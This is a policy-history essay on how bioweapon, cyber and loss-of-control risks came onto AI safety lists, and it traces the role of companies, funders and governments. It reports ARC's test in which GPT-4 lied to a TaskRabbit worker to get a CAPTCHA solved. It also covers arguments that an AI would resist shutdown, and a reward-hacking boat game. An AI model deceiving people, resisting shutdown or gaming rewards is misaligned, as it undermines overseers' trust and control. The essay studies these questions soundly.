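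Matheny's concerns were broader than the later list. He wanted international standards that put privacy first, to make the technology harder for surveillance states to misuse, and he said any regulatory framework should weigh civil liberties. The ethics side was also represented that day. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official record of the March hearing, includes a statement from Data & Society and testimony from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*.

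He also pointed out that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in the private sector, and suggested short-term government posts and security clearances for leading company experts. These measures would make officials better informed and give companies a regular way to influence them.

### Gryphon Scientific and Anthropic

When Matheny testified, Anthropic was already collecting its own evidence. It approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that in 2015 had analyzed the risks and benefits of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. Gryphon's founder, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, described the work for Anthropic to a Senate forum in December 2023 in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023).

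Gryphon had worked with developers of language models since that February. Its biologists repeatedly questioned the models about the knowledge an attacker would need. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated the models of several months or a year earlier, and these did significantly worse. Casagrande thought a study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and a study a year later might find models that could truly help an attacker.

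He said he was surprised and dismayed by how much the models knew, which suggests that Anthropic did not simply hire someone who already held a convenient view. But he also had a financial interest in the subject. By December, Gryphon was working with several developers on tests for future models, and widespread belief in the danger would mean more such contracts.

Casagrande also briefed White House officials. *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) describes him arriving with a small black box of test tubes. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. But the demonstration could not show how much a chatbot would help a beginner, or whether a specialist like Casagrande could have found the same information without one.

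Casagrande told the Senate forum that nobody had yet run a comparison large enough to answer that question. He also avoided claiming that the models' knowledge was enough for an attack. The officials who saw the test tubes may have remembered them better than this caveat.

### Amodei at the Senate

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the findings to Congress on 25 July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorted AI risks by when they would arrive. It classed privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation as short-term risks, and existential risk as a long-term one that he considered hard to approach through policy. He most wanted the senators to look at the risks of the next two to three years, when AI might help far more people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology.

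He based this on a six-month study with biosecurity experts. The study found that existing models could fill some gaps in an attacker's knowledge, but "incompletely and unreliably". If progress continued, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill all the gaps within two to three years unless developers added safeguards. He said Anthropic had recently briefed several US officials and private research institutes, and that all of them found the results disquieting.

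Amodei then proposed that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, with "top priority" given to misuse of biology, cyber systems or radiological materials. He said the tests "could also cover" bias, misinformation, privacy, child safety and copyright. Proposing this ranking is close to a textbook case of agenda-setting. It is harder to show that officials adopted the ranking from him, though President Biden's executive order that October required developers to test for weapons risks.

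The ranking could also have come from a sincere judgement about severity. Amodei asked for binding tests and said that they might slow AI development substantially, which was a risky request because his company's business depends on releasing models. He also credited Matheny with raising similar concerns in March. But his warning that bad actors could repurpose powerful open-source models supported limits on open-source competitors. Andrew Ng complained about this a few months later.

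Amodei's testimony covered more weapons than his evidence did. Anthropic had studied biology, and he wrote only that he suspected similar misuse was possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains. A chatbot's knowledge of pathogens does not show how much it could help someone who wants a nuclear bomb but lacks the nuclear material. But officials had treated biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as one category since 1948, so a finding about one could easily put the others on the list.

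Two academics, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified alongside Amodei (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, reported that Bengio called for international controls like those on nuclear technology and that Russell stressed how hard AI is to understand and control. Its headline, however, was about Amodei's subject, bioweapons. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023), a Reuters report, described senators of both parties as focused on a possible biological attack. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) also focused on Amodei and quoted his phrase about an "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

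The public record shows that a company executive changed the emphasis of a debate that had already begun. Matheny had given senators the same warning in March as one item among several. By the end of July, it was the main news from a hearing where the executive was one of three witnesses.

### What the experiments found

These warnings were based on the information people could get from chatbots. A better measure is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from existing tools such as search engines.

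*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and offered practical advice on obtaining them. The paper concluded that such models would make pandemic pathogens widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them. But the students never worked in a laboratory, and the abstract mentions no comparison group that used only the internet. In the same month, Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called it an open question whether current models were better than search engines for learning about dangerous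 topics.

The classroom study took place in a university course, so it is evidence that people outside the companies shared the concern, but it is poor evidence of how large the danger is.

RAND tested whether language models help people plan biological attacks. On 17 October 2023, its newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* announced a preliminary study and suggested that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest) reported the final results in January 2024. Fifteen teams of three researchers played groups such as a doomsday cult and had up to seven weeks to plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Eight experts scored each plan, and no one carried out any part of the plans.

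The plans made with a language model were not significantly more viable. Some of the models' answers were troubling, but these generally repeated information already online. Mouton and colleagues cautioned that differences between the people on each team probably mattered more than access to a model, and that the study did not measure how far the models were from being useful.

The more worrying findings came out first. RAND's preliminary report appeared two weeks before Biden signed his order, and the final report, which found no significant difference, appeared almost three months after he signed it. In between, Casagrande told the Senate forum that teams with a model had planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the scientific side. He called this result preliminary. The final report's main measure combined the two sides into a single score, so his account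 does not necessarily contradict it.

AI companies were indirectly involved in the RAND study. RAND paid for it from gifts and its own income, and AI laboratories gave the team secure access to their models. Gryphon, which had tested models for Anthropic, helped design the study and supplied 18 of its 45 role-players.

Gryphon also had a central part in an experiment that OpenAI ran itself. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about stages of a biological attack. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the rest also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a special version that did not refuse dangerous requests. Gryphon's specialists wrote the questions and scored the answers without knowing which group had produced them.

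Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 100 participants the study could have detected only very large effects. OpenAI described the gain as "at most a mild uplift" but concluded that more research was clearly and urgently needed. A company exaggerating the danger for publicity could have released a far more frightening study.

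Anthropic's tests, RAND's study and OpenAI's experiment were less independent than they look, because one small consultancy, Gryphon, worked on all three. Their conclusions still differed, which suggests that Gryphon did not simply give its clients whatever alarming findings they might have wanted.

### The laboratory trial

None of these studies involved laboratory work. The strongest evidence so far comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model the steps for making a virus, using harmless materials. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff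 who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, and people with chatbots found them less useful as the weeks passed.

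Too few people finished the trial's tasks to rule out that chatbots help novices. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% to finish without chatbots and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with chatbots got further on almost every step the team tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the success rate was about 1.4 times as high with chatbots, but the plausible range ran from a lower rate to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

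The trial ran as the two to three years in Amodei's forecast were beginning to run out. Its result is hard to reconcile with a claim that models had given beginners every missing piece by then. But his forecast was a warning about a risk, and the period it covered lasted until the summer of 2026, when stronger models were available. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The transcripts that experts gave the New York Times in 2026 suggest that chatbots can give alarming advice, while the trial shows how much a beginner can struggle to act on it.

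AI companies partly funded the study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The other funders were Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder of biosecurity, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which also assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff at six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for help with design and operations.

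Companies were considerably involved in the trial, yet the published result would undercut a campaign to raise alarm about AI. It could still help companies that want to release their models, because it is evidence that the models add little danger. The team registered its main measure before the trial began, which limited anyone's ability to choose a convenient result afterwards.

### Amplification

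AI companies did not invent the weapons risk. A Swiss government laboratory raised the misuse of drug-discovery AI with scientists who had never considered it, and Matheny told Congress about AI-designed pathogens before Amodei did. The dates are closer for chatbots than for specialised software, because Anthropic's study was already under way when Matheny testified. Even so, people could foresee without a company's prompting that a chatbot able to explain science might also explain dangerous science.

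There is good evidence that AI companies amplified concern about biological weapons, at least in Washington in 2023. Anthropic chose to study the subject, engaged the experts, briefed officials and asked senators to put testing for weapons risks ahead of testing for bias. It had model access and technical staff that most outside researchers lacked. The evidence is much weaker for chemical weapons, where the best-known work came from the Swiss invitation, and weaker still for nuclear and radiological weapons. Those probably came onto the list because governments already grouped all four together.

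The companies' effort probably did not decide the outcome either. Matheny had access to the same committees, and a government that already feared bioterrorism would probably have connected it with chatbots within a year or two. Anthropic more likely helped the concern arise sooner, become more prominent, and rank above harms like discrimination.

The concern outlasted a change of government. Cuts early in Donald Trump's second term depleted a White House biosecurity team that had grown to as many as 30 people under Biden, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By August 2026 the White House was strengthening safeguards again, and officials increasingly feared that AI could make deadly pathogens easier to create. The administration's own AI adviser had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation, so its officials had little reason to repeat the company's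 case as a favour. But after three years of warnings, they could not have formed their views in isolation from it.

AI companies' commercial interest in this category is easier to see now than it was in 2023. OpenAI's biodefence strategy includes giving vetted defenders special access to its tools and speeding up the development of medical countermeasures. A government that fears an attack might buy the same knowledge of biology that an attacker would want.

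## How cyberattacks and loss of control came onto the list

The American military began paying people to automate hacking almost a decade before Gryphon's biologists first questioned a chatbot. In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a two-year contest to learn whether AI systems could find, verify and patch flaws in software. About 100 teams entered in 2015, according to the winning team's account in IEEE Spectrum, *Mayhem, the Machine That Finds Software Vulnerabilities, Then Patches Them*. Seven reached the final on 4 August 2016, which DARPA (2016) called the world's first hacking tournament between machines alone. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the first prize of $2 million.

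In *Cyber Grand Challenge*, its description of the contest, DARPA hoped that machines might someday end the advantage that attackers have over defenders. But finding a flaw is the first step both in patching it and in exploiting it. That autumn, White House officials wrote in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that they expected AI to play a growing role in both offensive and defensive cyber operations.

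The contest is good evidence that a government agency raised the subject with public money, since the agency announced the contest before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It was no evidence that general-purpose AI would be good at hacking, because the finalists relied mostly on program-analysis methods that have little in common with a chatbot.

### The malicious-use report of 2018

Company employees joined the discussion in February 2018, when 26 people published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Most worked at universities, including Oxford, Cambridge and Yale, or at think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security. Others came from a civil liberties group, a computer security firm and OpenAI. The OpenAI authors included Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found Anthropic. Another author, Helen Toner, worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded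 much of the early research on AI risk.

Brundage, the lead author, and his colleagues divided the threats into digital, physical and political ones. One digital threat was spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a message that person is likely to trust. The work is slow, so attackers target few people this way, but software that did the research and writing could target thousands at once. Security researchers had already built a program that composed tailored Twitter posts and persuaded many recipients to click. Brundage and his colleagues acknowledged that the publicly known cases were still experiments like this one. The physical threats included drone attacks, and the political ones included propaganda aimed at individuals, faked video and mass surveillance by authoritarian states.

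Later lists kept almost all the digital threats, and some kept political manipulation, but surveillance and armed drones mostly disappeared. OpenAI staff had put their names to warnings about all these threats, which makes it harder to argue that the company always wanted surveillance and drones off the agenda. Governments buy both, so they had their own reasons to leave them out of rules for AI developers.

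One proposal in the report does fit the critics' suspicions. Brundage and his colleagues suggested that researchers explore "central access licensing", in which a developer keeps a model on its own servers and lets customers use it remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic later built their businesses this way. But in 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit with nothing to sell, so the proposal can hardly have protected an existing product.

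Cyberattacks got onto the list without a company championing them the way Anthropic championed the biology risk. The national security commission covered them in 2021, and Matheny named cyber weapons in March 2023. Four months later, Amodei mentioned them to senators, but only as a suspicion.

### Loss of control before the companies

The idea of losing control of AI is older than the AI industry, and it now appears in legislation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, point to obligations in California's Senate Bill 53, the EU's Code of Practice and a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal.

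In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people might be unable to interrupt a machine that acted faster than they could follow, so they would have to be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous draughts program, published the first reply from a computer company in the same journal that year. He rejected the warning, arguing that a machine had no will of its own and did only what its programmers had made it do.

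The statistician I. J. Good added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

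Neither man explained in detail why a machine with a harmless goal would resist control. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, did so in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. The robot cannot win games if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it win, and to resist changes to its goal, which would make it play less chess. The argument does not depend on the robot being conscious or hating anyone. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it to almost any goal and brought it to a wide readership in *Superintelligence* (2014).

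The argument's weak point is the assumption that a real system would pursue one goal so consistently and plan so well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe how later researchers tried to support it with cases in which software learned to pursue the wrong thing. In a well-known case from 2016, Clark and Amodei, then at OpenAI, trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. This shows that a stated reward can differ from the intended goal, but not that such a program would resist being switched off.

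People at AI companies therefore contributed evidence to the argument but did not start it. Open Philanthropy did not start it either, since its large grants on AI risk began only in 2015.

### What governments wrote in 2016 and 2021

Kayser-Bril claims that American government documents from 2016 never list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but this is hard to check because he does not name a document. The obvious candidate is the White House report of October 2016, which, read literally, contradicts him. It describes machines escaping human control and leaving people "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

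But officials raised this prospect only to set it aside. They noted that it had long been a subject of science fiction, put general AI at least decades away, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". They reasoned that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified, because the best preparation for extreme risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on the longer term. Seven years later, Amodei asked senators to rank these priorities in nearly the opposite order.

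The rest of the report supports Kayser-Bril. Officials discussed courts' use of apparently biased software to predict reoffending, and two of their 23 recommendations concerned the fairness of AI systems that help make decisions about individuals. No recommendation mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril is right that extinction was not among the risks officials meant to act on, but wrong if he means that they had never considered it. Müller and Spielkamp write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that his employer, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously alongside current ones.

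The White House had asked the public for comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from those that dealt with safety. MIRI, a research institute that had worked on loss of control for years, was itself among the respondents, and its selection is not a representative sample. It does show that the industry had no common position:

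- Bostrom's institute at Oxford proposed four research topics, including how to stop an algorithm from resisting interruption, on which it had worked with Google DeepMind. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI asked for public funding to help researchers align AI systems with their users' values.
- The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called fears of rogue AI hypothetical and said they rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, said doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs.
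- The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society in America, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It nevertheless wanted a discipline of AI safety engineering, and treated loss of control as a problem that AI shares with other autonomous systems.

Company researchers had more success with a modest version of the problem. Amodei, then at Google, was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), and he spoke at a White House workshop that year. The paper gave the example of a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase to finish faster, or covers up a mess so that it no longer sees it. Officials quoted the examples at length and recommended work towards a mature field of safety engineering. They also blamed "influential industry leaders" for drawing attention to the frightening version, and President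 Obama mentioned Elon Musk in an interview about it. Prominent technologists were already raising the alarm in 2016, but the government declined to act on it.

Britain's government took a different view before ChatGPT existed. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, it said that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals differ from human ones. It planned to work on catastrophic risks with national security officials, the defence ministry and leading researchers. The company DeepMind could have influenced this decision through its head, Demis Hassabis, who had become an adviser to the government's Office for AI in 2018. Academics in Oxford and Cambridge had also been pressing the concern for years. The strategy does not reveal who persuaded the government, but it shows that a government could adopt the concern without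 the open letters of 2023.

### From an argument to a test

An official who accepted Bostrom's argument in 2021 still could not have told a company what to do about it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made the problem practical by narrowing it to whether a model could copy itself and cover its own costs, which several companies now test. Paul Christiano founded ARC after leaving OpenAI. Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became METR.

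OpenAI gave the team early access to GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The researchers connected the model to a program that carried out its commands and returned the results, so it could plan each step based on the result of the last. It could also hand tasks to copies of itself. They tested it on parts of the larger problem, such as setting up a language model on a new server, sending a deceptive message to a particular person and hiding its traces on a computer.

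In ARC's tests, GPT-4 could not replicate by itself. Newspapers focused on its exchange with a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for small jobs. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had carried out the steps on the website for the model, so the episode was evidence that it could produce a useful lie, but poor evidence that it could operate unaided. ARC tested an early version of the model and could not give it extra training for the tasks, which might have improved its performance.

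In May 2023, two months after the test, 21 people published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, with Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind as first author. They defined extreme risks by their scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their list of nine capabilities that could lead to such harm included cyber offence, weapons acquisition, deception, manipulation and self-proliferation, which is close to what ARC had tested. They advised developers to test whether a model has such capabilities and, separately, whether it tends to use them harmfully. When testing for capabilities, they wrote, developers should assume that someone would misuse the model or that its goals would go wrong.

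This approach put weapons, hacking and loss of control into one procedure, although the three worries had different histories. A company could run one programme of tests and a government could ask for the results. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The others, including Yoshua Bengio and Christiano, came from universities and non-profits. Thirteen company employees therefore helped write the template that companies would follow, which is stronger evidence of company influence than anything in the earlier history of loss of control.

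The emphasis on testing may also have narrowed the list without anyone intending it. A developer can check for itself, before release, whether a model writes working attack code. Finding out whether a hiring system treats applicants unfairly usually requires studying the employers who use it and the people they reject. Silva and Oduro found a similar divide in research when they had a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements. Direct harm to society was mentioned in 11% of safety papers, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Abstracts are a rough guide to what papers contain, but the gap is large.

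Testing cannot be the whole explanation, because people can test for bias too. The 2016 White House report described how auditors could feed invented data into a system and look for unfair results. Shevlane and his colleagues could have proposed such checks, but they chose a damage threshold that would exclude most cases of bias.

### The network around Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy funded many of the non-profits in this history. In October 2023 Politico published an article about it, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Many effective altruists give high priority to risks that could kill everyone.

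Open Philanthropy paid, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* puts Horizon's initial funding at $2.9 million. The three senators who worked most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow went straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI.

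The think tanks received far more. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million around its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. It gave RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 to study AI and biosecurity. It also gave $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction letter of May 2023.

These grants make some of the earlier witnesses look less independent. Matheny, who warned Congress about AI-designed pathogens before Amodei did, was CSET's founding director and was running RAND when it received the 2023 grants, which he could spend at his discretion. He had no company salary, but that September he joined the trust that oversees Anthropic. His March warnings came before the RAND grants and his role in the trust but after CSET's funding, so they count as independent of the companies, though much less clearly of the network.

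The network also had financial and personal ties to the companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when the company was still a non-profit, and received a seat on its board. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a house with her brother Dario.

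Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that the emphasis on existential dangers would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had spoken for the ethics side at the Senate in March, said Congress might focus on AI only once. Both thought licences would protect the leading companies.

In response to the accusations, Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, called it misguided to think that money motivated the funders or their grantees, and said many grantees did not share the concern about catastrophe. He argued that rules for the most capable models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. RAND and CSET said donors had no control over their findings. RAND's spokesman added that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects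 of AI at the same time. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the organization did not screen fellows for their beliefs and that Congress needed experts so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it.

Zwetsloot's first claim is hard to reconcile with a document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The document said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed a range of views. The charge in Fortune that the influence was covert (Lazzaro, 2023) is weaker, because Politico found many of the fellows on Horizon's own website. A better example of secrecy is a licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott of RAND said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked them to keep it off the public internet, and RAND explained that it was not yet final.

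The dispute over licensing also shows that the network was not simply a front for the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman supported licensing, as Alstott and Matheny did, but Anthropic's Jack Clark publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". In May 2024, about seven months after its first report, Politico described a campaign against the network's programme by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. By then Representative Ted Lieu, who had once called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI, wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop.

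Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) was funding work on AI risk years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so its concern cannot have come from a wish to protect that investment, though such a wish could have influenced later choices. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Moskovitz moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally, but the charity has more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

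### Counting the independent voices

Funding is only part of the explanation. Silva and Oduro report that Ahmed and colleagues (2023) describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group whose members share methods, vocabulary and assumptions about which problems matter. It developed mostly outside universities and relies on overlapping funding sources. Researchers in such a community can agree without being told to, because they read the same work and hire one another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a field's boundaries help determine whom governments treat as experts, and that work on bias and privacy often falls outside AI safety.

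The group was small, and five people co-wrote both of the main papers, the malicious-use report of 2018 and the extreme-risks paper of 2023. Between the two, Clark had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Allan Dafoe and Sebastian Farquhar had moved from Oxford to Google DeepMind. A policymaker who saw universities endorse the worry in 2018 and companies endorse it in 2023 might have taken these as two independent endorsements, though they came partly from the same people.

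Eight of the 2023 paper's 21 authors did not work for a company. Three of them worked at ARC or the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had both received money from Open Philanthropy. The other five had no employer known to depend on this funder, though a fuller search might find more ties. Bengio is the most important of the five, because his reputation rested on decades of work unrelated to AI risk.

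Some recipients held their views before they received grants. Stuart Russell was writing about loss of control by 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy helped launch his research centre at Berkeley. The grants then paid for more researchers, more reports and more staff in the offices that write laws. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, although rapid progress in AI would have attracted some of those researchers even without the grants.

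Cyber offence would probably have reached the list without the companies or the network, because defence officials were already paying for the technology. The idea of loss of control is independent of both, but it depended heavily on people employed or funded by one or the other to go from a paragraph that the White House set aside in 2016 to a standard test in 2023.

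## The White House commitments of July 2023 and the texts that followed them

By mid-2023, researchers had turned worries about weapons, hacking and loss of control into tests that a developer could run. The White House asked companies to run such tests and to test for discrimination too. On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, and other governments soon borrowed the wording.

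### From April to July 2023

In April 2023, Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other firms to discuss the cybersecurity risks their tools created, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. She also urged them to consider watermarking AI-made content, which became one of the eight commitments.

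On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four leading AI companies. The evening before, on the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a reporter asked a senior official whether the government was worried about hacking, disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. The official listed five kinds of risk: safety and security, from autonomous vehicles to cyberattacks; civil rights, such as bias in housing or employment decisions; privacy; trust in democracy; and jobs. Nobody on the call mentioned biological or chemical weapons. The official added that dealing with present harms would provide the basis for responding to much more powerful systems later, which is similar to the reasoning in the White House report of 2016.

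Eleven weeks later, the list included biological, chemical and radiological weapons and models that copy themselves. The change suggests that someone raised these subjects with the White House in the meantime, or that security officials who were not on the call already had them in mind. The transcript does not show which explanation is correct, because the official was answering one question and gave only "some of the primary categories".

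There is little public information about who wrote the commitments. Neither the White House document nor FedScoop names the drafters. The Associated Press reported that the administration had brokered the deal (*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, carried by PBS, 2023). Nick Clegg of Meta called it a "White House-led process". Officials also consulted other countries, including Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told NPR that companies had a responsibility to make their products safe (Michigan Public, 2023).

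These accounts agree that the White House was in charge, but everyone who gave them benefited from saying so. Officials wanted credit for making companies act, and companies wanted their pledges to look like more than self-regulation. Even if the White House led the process, it could have relied on drafts from companies.

### What the companies agreed to

In the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to carry out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. They would give "significant attention" to five subjects:

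- ways a system could lower the barriers to biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- its ability to find and exploit flaws in software
- the effects of connecting it to tools, including its capacity to control physical systems
- its capacity to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

The document does not rank the five. Two other commitments also covered discrimination. Companies would discuss effects on fairness and bias when they reported on a new model, and their research priorities would include avoiding discrimination and protecting privacy.

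The commitments needed the companies' consent, which gave them a chance to keep discrimination out, but they signed a text that named both catastrophic risks and discrimination. This is evidence against the claim that they used catastrophe to keep discrimination off the agenda. But signing committed them to little, and a company could sign and still oppose a law on discrimination. The commitments were not legally binding, and the Associated Press noted that they did not say who would audit the companies. They covered only generative models more powerful than any then available, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. They also excluded software that screens job applicants, unless it ran on one of these future models.

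The commitments Anthropic signed did not rank tests for weapons and cyber risks above tests for bias. Four days after the announcement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked senators to adopt that ranking.

### Five lists compared

Four later texts show what became of the July list. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, adopted the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a class of "dual-use foundation models" by the dangers they could pose. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the EU's AI Act of 2024, gives examples of systemic risk, though recitals explain a law and do not create duties. In May 2024, sixteen organisations signed commitments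 that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces them.

In the table, "kept", "added" and "dropped" describe each text in relation to the July testing list.

| Risk | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Executive order's definition, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
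|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Kept; added nuclear weapons and non-state actors | Kept; added nuclear weapons and non-experts | Kept; added nuclear weapons | Dropped |
| Cyber offence | Finding and exploiting flaws, with a note on defensive uses | Kept, with the note | Kept, without the note | Kept, without the note | Dropped |
| Tools and physical systems | Named | Kept; added critical infrastructure | Dropped | Kept; added critical infrastructure | Dropped |
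| Loss of control | Self-replication | Kept; added models that train other models | Replaced by evasion of human control through deception | Kept; added models that train other models and alignment with human intent | Dropped |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Kept | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Privacy | Only in the research pledge | Added | Absent | Added | Absent |
| Disinformation and democracy | Absent | Added | Absent | Added | Absent |
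| Chain reactions across a city or community | Absent | Added | Absent | Added | Absent |

The table shows that the list grew in some texts and shrank in others. The G7 and the EU made it longer, mostly by adding items about rights and society. The American order made it shorter, and the Seoul text has no list of hazards, only a promise to deal with "severe risks".

### How the wording travelled

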